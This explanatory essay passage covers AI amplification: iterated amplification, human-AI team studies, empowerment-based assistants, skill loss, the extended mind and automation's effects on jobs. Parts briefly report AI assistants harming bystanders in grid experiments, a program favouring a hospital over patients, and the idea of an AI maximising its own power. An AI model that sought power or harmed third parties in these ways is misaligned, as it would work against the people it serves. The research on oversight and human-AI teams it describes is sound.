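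The comparison with organisations is less reassuring than it sounds, because firms and hospitals employ people who spend years absorbing a subject, and much of their success may depend on one person understanding the entire problem. If the trained model reaches its answers by its own method, it may also not reason as the doctor did, or agree with her on unfamiliar cases. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version that tries to address this by having the amplified human inspect the model at intervals during training.

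A later experiment with real people gave the objection some support. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries, with people judging the results at each level. The model produced sensible summaries of whole books, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Many read more like lists of events than accounts of a story. A story's meaning often depends on connections between distant chapters, which are easy to lose when each summary covers only one part. But the models of 2021 were much weaker than current ones, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the failure came from splitting the books.

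### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Dividing work among copies of a model has since become common. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research assistant in which a lead model splits a query among several others and combines their findings. The company reported that this system beat a single model by about 90% on an internal test, though such systems used roughly 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The result supports iterated amplification's assumption that several coordinated copies can do better than one. But here a model, rather than a person, decides how to divide the question and what to make of the answers. Human judgement enters through the query and the model's earlier training.

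Related work tries to get good supervision from weak supervisors without splitting questions. In *EnsemW2S* (2024), Agrawal, Ding and colleagues trained several weak models on examples of human-level difficulty, combined their predictions token by token, and used the result to train a stronger model to handle harder examples. The stronger model improved more than it did with simpler supervision. The weak models stand in for people, as the short program did in 2018, but people may fail in ways that weak models do not.

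A more demanding test of the 2018 proposal would have doctors break real cases into parts over several rounds, train a model on their conclusions after each round, and compare the model's final diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

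## Amplifying people: joint performance, empowerment and skill

Iterated amplification uses a person's judgement to train a better model. In a simpler sense that is nearly as old as the Turing test, amplification means improving what the person herself can do.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that machines could amplify intellect as they already amplified muscle. He reasoned that solving a puzzle largely means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, and that intelligence tests mostly score people on how well they select. If intellectual power is the power to select well, then machines that help with selection can increase it. The argument does not settle whether machines should work with people or without them, because it applies equally to a program that helps a doctor pick the right diagnosis and one that picks it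 with no doctor present.

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers do the preparatory work, such as looking up data and plotting graphs. He had kept a record of his working hours and found that this preparation took about 85% of his thinking time. He conceded that machines might eventually outthink people without help, and recommended symbiosis for the long period before that happened.

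Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, published *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962. He treated ability as the product of a system made up of a person, the language she thinks in, and her tools, methods and training. To show how much depends on the tools, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. If every pencil were that heavy, people would write down much less and would probably think differently. His framework suggests why a hospital may gain little from buying a good diagnostic program if it leaves its doctors' methods and training unchanged.

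By 2009 many people were using such systems daily on the web. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1* (Rodriguez and Pepe, 2009) argued that imitating people was not a natural use of computers and proposed that AI should aim to amplify human abilities instead. Computers are most useful where people are weak, such as in comparing long lists of numbers. A search engine uses people's decisions about which pages to link to and calculates a ranking that no person could.

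Rodriguez and Pepe imagined algorithms with so much data that they would be "more fit to determine the life course of an individual human" than that person or her family. An algorithm that picked a woman's career might make her happy, but it would take over one of the choices that amplification is supposed to support.

### When a pair beats its better member

In a hypothetical test, a doctor and a diagnostic program examine the same 100 patients. Both are right in 70 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the program in 15, and neither in 5. The doctor's own score is therefore 80 and the program's is 85.

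Suppose the doctor now sees the program's answers and makes the final decisions. If she keeps every answer they agree on, she gets 70 cases right, and the rest of her score depends on the 25 cases in which only one of them is right. To beat the program's score of 85, she has to choose the correct answer in more than 15 of those 25 cases, or over 60%.

This is harder than it sounds, because she would reach exactly 60% just by always siding with the program. To do better, she has to know something about when it fails. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would average 82.5, more than she scores alone but less than the program does. If she always chose correctly, she would score 95.

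More generally, suppose that only the person is right in a share *a* of cases, and only the AI in a larger share *b*. The pair beats the AI when the person chooses the right answer in more than *b*/(*a* + *b*) of these disagreements. Better AI usually raises this threshold. Suppose a new version of the program is right in 92 cases, with only the doctor right in 4 cases and only the program right in 16. To beat the program, she must now choose correctly in more than 80% of these 20 disagreements, and even perfect choices would add only four cases to the program's score.

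*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures of this kind. In the study, 416 paid online raters judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The raters' most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the raters' answer was right on 12.7% of items, and only the model's on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%, and would have needed to pick the right side in just over 55% of these disagreements to beat the model.

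The researchers could not find a method that did this reliably. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

The raters also received help before they answered. In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on items that Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another method, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on items that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help led the raters to agree with the models more, including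 when the models were wrong, so they lost many of the corrections that made them worth consulting.

These results may not apply to specialists such as doctors, since the raters came from a pool of online workers who take on AI-related tasks. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that are difficult for AI models, and they caution that their comparisons do not prove that the help caused the changes. Still, the pattern suggests that a hospital should check how often its doctors catch the program's mistakes, as well as whether their average accuracy has gone up.

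### Overlap and double counting

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why human–AI pairs succeed or fail. It distinguishes how much the AI's advice adds to what a person already knows from how badly the person uses that advice.

Good advice can be very valuable if it rests on separate evidence. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other hasn't been consulted, the chance that the patient has the disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%, which might be enough to justify treatment. But if they had read the same scan and always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 6.5% after the second flag.

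Amin and colleagues define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If a program bases its advice on ten facts and the doctor knows six of them, λ is 0.6. Correlation neglect means treating the advice as if there were no overlap. A doctor who suspects cancer because of a shadow on a scan may become much more confident when the program agrees, even though the program's advice is based on the same shadow.

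In their main model, the person estimates an unknown number, such as the size of a tumour, and her loss is the average squared error. The precision of the evidence is one divided by its variance, so higher is better. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The losses are then

- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
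- person with AI, counting shared evidence twice: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 1/T is the loss she would have if all the evidence were independent. The rest is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. The table applies their formulas with τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.6, and lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, combining perfectly |
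|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The person who double-counts does slightly worse with the weak AI, because its advice adds little new information and makes her overconfident in what she already knew. When the AI's evidence is as good as hers, the pair does better than either would alone. But the strongest AI does better without her, because her double counting now does more harm than her own evidence does good. Advice of any quality would help her if the overlap were below one half, but with an overlap above 0.75, the pair would never beat both of its members, however good the AI was.

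A person who combined the evidence perfectly would improve on the AI in every row. But with the strongest AI, the improvement is only from 0.400 to 0.397, so a hospital might reasonably ask whether it was worth the doctor's time. Amin and colleagues conclude that if people keep misusing AI in the same way as it improves, relying on the AI alone will eventually give the best results. Better training or a better display could delay this. For example, the program could show the doctor which of its reasons are missing from her own notes.

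The conclusion also assumes that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because better systems draw more facts from the same pool. A new sensor or kind of record could change this. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss, which is nearly the opposite of training it to imitate them. A program that learned medicine by reproducing doctors' notes may share much of their evidence and many of their errors, so it could be a poor partner for them even if it imitates them well.

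### What the experiments have found

The standard summary of the earlier evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set yielded 370 comparisons. The paper expresses every difference as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, so that results on different tasks, such as those involving diagnoses and hotel reviews, can be compared.

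People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (effect size −0.23). A doctor who tossed a coin to choose between their own diagnosis and that of a more accurate AI would show the same pattern on average.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One of the original studies found both results using the same design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They didn't test this explanation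 directly, but it fits the arithmetic of disagreements.

They also found that pairs showed performance losses on decisions, where people choose from fixed options, and gains on creative tasks such as writing text or making images. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start.

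Most of these systems were not generative AI, so the newer results matter more. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe an updated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, drawn from 420 papers. Generative AI improved people's performance by 0.53, but the human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The margins of error of this estimate and the 2024 one overlap widely, so the difference between them doesn't show that pairing has become less effective. The newer estimate also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters didn't test the AI alone.

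Human-AI pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the arrangement Licklider had wanted. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, although they had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. Neither finding proves cause and effect. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

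How much these losses should worry transhumanists depends on what they want from the pair. A patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis has good reason to care that the program does better alone. But amplification only requires people to do better with a system than without it, and on that measure the results are encouraging. There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge. The program might favor the hospital's interests over the patient's, or the law might require a doctor to decide. In such cases, having a person decide means accepting some loss of accuracy, which better ways of working together could reduce.

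### Empowerment as a training goal

Accuracy is a poor measure of help when a task has no correct answer, or when the assistant does not know what the person wants. Some researchers therefore train assistants to increase people's empowerment instead.

In its original form, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions A and the later state of the world S′:

E = max I(A; S′),

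where the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by observing another. If a woman can reliably walk to any of four rooms, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks a door to four more, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. She gains the extra bit whether or not she ever goes through the door.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses empowerment as the variety of states that can follow, minus the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. Suppose a building has eight floors grouped into four pairs, and its lift is faulty, so each button takes you at random to one of the two floors in a pair. You can still reach all eight floors, which is 3 bits of variety, but you can't control which floor of the pair you get, which is 1 bit of uncertainty.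 Your empowerment is 2 bits, the same as with four floors and a working lift.

Researchers first used empowerment to give artificial agents a reason to explore. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Salge and Polani later suggested keeping human empowerment high as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics, and others began to build assistants around approximations of empowerment. The approach is attractive because an assistant can be useful without guessing anyone's goal, which avoids much of the difficulty in coherent extrapolated volition.

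*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which suggest code as someone types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to fix the part where the assistant misjudged her plans.

The Empower method starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the code that follows is. It then finds the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a chosen threshold, and trains the assistant to write that much and stop. The programmer would have little influence by typing predictable code herself, but she probably has a decision to make where the code becomes hard to predict, so the assistant leaves that part to her.

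In tests where another AI model played the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on difficult problems by 192% on average over assistants trained simply to continue the code. Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant that could write only short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would prefer Empower. It made fewer suggestions than the other assistant (about 208 per person, against 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, against 6.2%). They also deleted less of the code they had accepted.

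The preference is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. It is weaker evidence of empowerment, because Empower measures predictability, and completing predictable text does not always empower the user. For example, the dose of a common drug is a very predictable line in a prescription, but it may be the line that a doctor most needs to think about. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems and left other kinds of code for later work.

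### Unwanted options and other people

Empowerment counts options whether or not anyone wants them. The woman gains the same bit whether the four extra rooms are laboratories or broom cupboards. The smoker who would rather be rid of her craving might ask an assistant to keep cigarettes out of the house, and an assistant that only maximised her options would refuse. Counting her options over a longer period might help, because smoking could shorten her life and leave her less time for other things. But an assistant that refused to close off any option would be no help to people who want to commit themselves, for instance by marrying or giving up drink.

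Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people understand their options. If somebody secretly rearranged the labels on the lift buttons, each button would still lead reliably to one floor, so empowerment would still be 3 bits, but passengers would keep getting out on the wrong floor.

Because the maximum is hard to calculate, Ellis and colleagues, among others, use *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information given how a person actually behaves. But a woman who has made up her mind and always goes to the library has an effective empowerment of zero, because her action is certain and so carries no information. Taken literally, the measure would therefore favour keeping her undecided.

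A user's gains can also leave other people worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander on small grids where boxes could block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and then measured the bystander's. For comparison, they trained another assistant to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They counted a layout as harmful if the bystander had less influence than when the assistant acted at random.

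| What the assistant could do | Harmful layouts, empowerment goal | Harmful layouts, inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harming the bystander was never the assistant's aim. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's destination, couldn't pull them back, and stayed there, in the bystander's way. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him didn't help the user. Yang and colleagues compare this to an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so nobody else on the team can book one.

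Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal did at least as much harm as the empowerment assistants, and far more once they could freeze the bystander. Empowerment is therefore not unusually dangerous by this standard. The researchers think it did better in the last test because its calculation included random movement by the bystander, so the assistant had less reason to stop him.

An obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. In a preliminary test on 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed him, an assistant that added his empowerment to the user's increased his in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. Somebody also has to decide how much weight each person gets, a problem Goertzel faced when combining the goals of a whole population. The experiments show that helping one person as much as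 possible can be bad for another even when nobody intends it, but the grids were only five squares by five, so the percentages don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders.

Ellis and colleagues mention a more alarming possibility, that someone might train an AI to maximise its *own* empowerment. Such an AI would seek power for whatever purpose it later had.

### What remains when the help is withdrawn

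If an assistant unlocks a door for the woman but takes the key away when it leaves, she has 3 bits of empowerment while it is with her and 2 bits afterwards, or fewer if she has forgotten her way around in the meantime. This matters a good deal to transhumanists, for whom only a lasting gain counts as enhancement.

In a 2017 article, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen distinguished tools that do people's thinking for them from tools that change how people think. Someone who divides two numbers on a calculator gets the answer and learns little. Someone who works with a spreadsheet for years may start to see a business as a set of interdependent quantities, and can still think that way without the spreadsheet. Most experiments on human-AI pairs can't distinguish these effects because they measure people only while they have the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not show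 whether people keep their skills, which researchers would have to measure by testing people without the AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. While practising mathematics, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

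The tutor avoided the harm and more than doubled students' performance in the practice sessions, but it left no measurable gain in what they could do alone. The exams came soon after the practice sessions, so the study can't show what a year with a good tutor would do. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, which suggests that people's own reports are a poor guide to whether AI is improving them.

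Adults learning a new skill can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better than those who only had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions. The study was small, covered a single session, and tested whether people gain a new skill, not whether they lose one they already have.

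The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations done *without* the AI, before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

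A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and it happened within months. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else may have caused the fall. For example, the doctors performed more colonoscopies in the later period and might have been more tired. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot growths or had only become less attentive, in which case they might recover quickly.

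Some evidence suggests that AI help does not always leave people less capable. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. When the system went down, workers who had used it still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, many of which reflected the habits of the company's best workers. However, these unplanned outages are less reliable evidence than a designed experiment.

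Whether people still practise could explain these studies' results fairly well. The support workers read each suggestion and decided what to send, so they saw hundreds of examples of good answers. The students with the ordinary chatbot could skip the reasoning that the exercise was meant to teach. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it across such different settings. If it is right, the most convenient assistant will often be bad for learning, and people who want to become more capable will sometimes have to choose a less helpful one.

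### Tools as parts of the mind

A transhumanist could object to testing people by taking their tools away. If a surgeon sees poorly without her glasses, that doesn't show that the glasses never improved her sight. Rodriguez and Pepe make the point with the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Outside the body it would soon die, and nobody would call it intelligent, yet it contributes a great deal to a person's intelligence. They conclude that tests of intelligence need not be limited to what is inside the body.

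The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument for this view in "The Extended Mind" (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as she did before she recalled it. They reason that if a process would count as thinking in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

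On this view, a program could enhance a doctor even if she could not work without it. Taking it away would be more like injuring her than testing her. More's "synthesis" of people and their machines would also not require surgery, because a tool could become part of a person through how she used it.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted its contents at some earlier time. Not every useful object meets these conditions, and most AI assistants fail the last one. Otto wrote his own entries, but the doctor is seeing the program's answer for the first time and may not know where it came from.

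Automatic trust is a more serious problem. The evidence on pairs suggests that people do best when they know which answers to doubt, and the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues missed more of the AI's errors when the AI helped them. If the doctor trusts the program as readily as Otto trusts his notebook, the program comes closer to being part of her mind, but she becomes less able to correct it. A defender of the extended mind could reply that people sometimes doubt their own memories, and those memories are still theirs. That is true, but people have a lifetime of experience with their memories' mistakes, and a program's mistakes may change with its next update.

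Withdrawal tests would still be useful even if Clark and Chalmers are right about what counts as part of a mind. A doctor who relies on a program that works all day might have every ability that an enhanced doctor would have. Her patients still need to know what happens if the network fails, and she has reason to care whether the company that owns the program can change it, raise its price or take it away. A company has no such control over Inga's memory of the museum's address, though she might forget it.

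## How imitation leads to replacement at work, and the disputed remedy

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program can use it to help its doctors or to employ fewer of them, and the doctors seldom make that decision. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the effort to build human-like machines pushes employers to replace workers, and that the people who lose out may be unable to reverse the change later.

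### From imitation to dependence

His argument starts with single tasks. When a machine does what a worker already does, her employer can compare their prices, but the employer still needs her if the machine lets her do something neither could do alone. A machine that substitutes for her weakens her position when she asks for more pay, because the employer would lose less if she left. More of the gains then go to whoever owns the machine.

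Most economically useful knowledge used to be in people's heads, where nobody else could own it. A hospital can't sell its doctor's experience, or keep it when she resigns. But once a developer has trained a system on the records of her work, a company can own, copy and sell much of what she knew. Brynjolfsson draws here on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. No contract covers every situation, and whoever controls an indispensable asset has more bargaining power over whatever the contract leaves out. Workers who stop being indispensable therefore lose influence over decisions as well as income.

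In the last step, concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, and the result could be "an equilibrium where those without power have no way to improve their outcomes". Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but the recipients could do little if the people in control later cut their share. He compares this with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, though the winners mostly didn't.

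A transhumanist might be glad to see machines take over all paid work if everyone received a good income and had time for better things. On this argument, though, people would have nothing to bargain with, so the income would last only as long as the machines' owners were willing to pay it. Wide access to enhancements such as life extension or brain implants would also depend on the owners' willingness to provide it.

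The political step in this argument is the least certain. Retired people do no paid work, yet in many democracies they defend their pensions effectively by voting. But they live among workers who expect to retire too, and nobody knows whether an electorate in which hardly anyone worked could protect itself as well.

### What a substitute and a complement do to a wage

Suppose a clerk produces work worth $30 an hour. If a program can do the same work for $10 an hour, employers have little reason to pay her more than about $10. The other $20 goes to the employer, or to customers if competition brings prices down. Suppose instead that the program costs $10 an hour but works only with a clerk, and doubles her output. Together they produce work worth $60 an hour, so after paying for the program the employer could pay her up to $50.

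| | Output per hour | Cost of the program | Most an employer would pay the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $30 | none | $30 |
| Program that replaces her | $30 | $10 | about $10 |
| Program that doubles her output | $60 | $10 | $50 |

The $50 is the most the employer would pay. If plenty of other people could use the program just as well and would work for $25, the employer will pay about $25 and keep the rest. The clerk gets a large rise only if her skill is scarce or employers are competing for her.

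The effect on clerks also depends on how much clerical work the employer can sell. If customers want only $60 worth an hour, the employer needs one clerk with the program instead of two without it. Both clerks will compete for that job, and wages may fall even though the program complements whichever clerk gets it. Brynjolfsson gives the jet engine as an example that turned out better for workers. It let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour, and demand for air travel rose so much that airlines employed more pilots than before. Whether clerks would do as well as pilots depends on customer demand, so the engineers who designed the program can't determine the outcome.

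### Why automation is the easier choice

Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and governments all favour automation more than they should.

Researchers find it convenient to copy an existing human ability because they know the task is possible and can compare their machine with a person. A machine that does something new offers neither advantage. Researchers have also spent decades answering philosophers who listed things computers would never do, such as playing chess or translating languages.

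Managers can use a machine to replace a person at one task without reorganising everything around it, and they can run a simple trial to see whether the machine does the task as well. Wages are the largest item in almost every company's budget, and cutting them is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

The tax system also encourages companies to replace workers. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit with AI, but one employs a thousand people and the other nobody, the first company and its staff pay payroll and income taxes that the second avoids. Companies also train too few people, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

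He argues that automation is also the less valuable choice. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but their medicine would still have included bloodletting, done by machines. Most of the growth in living standards since then came from new goods rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

That example assumes machines that copy the Greeks' work and never invent anything, so it is a poor guide to a system that could also do research, which many AGI developers want to build. Brynjolfsson also cites his own finding that none of 950 occupations consisted entirely of tasks machine learning could do. The finding dates from 2018, before modern language models, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

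### When one person's automation helps another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that the effects depend less on whether a machine automates a task than on whose task it automates. If a machine copies a rare and well-paid skill, people without that skill can do jobs that were closed to them.

London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps copied this ability. Taxi drivers' pay fell, but anyone who could drive could now carry passengers. According to Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*, a version of the paper for policymakers, the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times that number now drive for Uber. These figures don't show how many hours the new drivers work or how much they earn.

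The three economists also offer a formal model, illustrated here with invented hospital figures. Treating a patient is worth $100 and takes an hour of diagnosis and an hour of care. A doctor does both, so she treats one patient every two hours and earns up to $50 an hour. A nurse can give the care but not the diagnosis, and could earn $30 an hour outside the hospital.

A program now provides diagnoses for $20 each. The nurse can spend both hours on care, enough for two patients, but separating diagnosis from care wastes a quarter of the effort, so she treats one and a half. That care is worth $150, which leaves $120 after $30 for the program, or $60 an hour. If hospitals have to compete for nurses, her pay could double. The doctor can earn $60 an hour in the same way, but she no longer has an advantage over the nurse.

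Agrawal and his co-authors accept that the outcome can be worse. If everyone in the sector were already a doctor and the program cost $40 per patient, using it would leave $90 for two hours' work, less than the $100 a doctor produces without it. Even a program the hospital never buys can hurt the doctor, because the hospital can mention it when they negotiate her pay.

The good outcome depends on demand and on the price of the program, either of which could easily change. A doctor and two nurses with the program treat four and a half patients in the time the doctor used to treat one, and the model assumes that each patient is still worth $100. If insurers would not pay for that many, the price of treatment would fall, and so would wages. A company with the only such program could also charge almost $60 per patient, which would leave the nurse with barely more than the $30 an hour she could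 earn elsewhere. The Brookings version concedes that the owners of AI might capture the gains in this way, which is very close to Brynjolfsson's own worry about who controls the technology.

The reply is a stronger challenge to the idea that augmentation naturally promotes equality. Computers and the internet did things that people could not do, so they count as augmentation, but Agrawal and colleagues argue that they mostly helped people who were already well educated and well paid. Computers also took over much routine bookkeeping and clerical work, so one could equally call them automation. The three economists admit this and say the difficulty of classifying such technologies is part of their point.

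The nurse's case is attractive to a transhumanist who cares about wide access. In a district without doctors, the program would imitate a doctor and so let the nurse do more for her patients.

### A defence of Turing

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks it is a mistake to blame Turing's imitation game for the replacement of workers. The wish to automate is much older than AI. Nineteenth-century knitting frames imitated the work of skilled craftsmen so well that ordinary buyers couldn't tell the difference. A frame's operator could produce far more than any craftsman, so one might say the frame augmented him, but several other people lost their livelihoods, which put them in the position of the second clerk.

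Gonçalves also attacks one of Brynjolfsson's favourite examples, Jeff Bezos, whom Brynjolfsson praises for reinventing the bookshop instead of replacing its cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have, and whether its warehouse machines augment the workers or the other way round. He concludes that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague, little tested and poorly supported by economic history. He would rather question an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and he wonders why people object to automating office work when they accepted automation in factories.

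The warehouse is a good counterexample because the argument that Amazon augments people rests largely on what its customers gained. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart, which is partly why he prefers broad measures, such as tax changes and training, to rules about particular technologies. But Gonçalves's alternative, democratic control of technology, faces the problem that the trap describes, since people need some power before they can take control.

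### What payroll records show

The distinction has now been tested to some extent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examine records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how far language models could do their tasks and divide them into five groups.

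They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

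Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by laying them off. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the people affected, because they were never hired.

The study also separates occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they use it to complement their work. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, each standard-deviation increase in automating use is associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percentage points. Complementary use shows no such fall, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it is associated with a rise of 2.4 points. These results are consistent with the view that Brynjolfsson's distinction matters.

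The pattern has other possible causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. The researchers tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

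| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| all three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap, but education explains at least half. None of the figures in the last two rows is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that education may be how AI has its effect, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. That is plausible, but it also means the data can't easily distinguish the effect of AI from that of anything else that has been bad for young graduates.

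There are further reasons for caution. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, adds that the estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they allow for each firm's overall hiring. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

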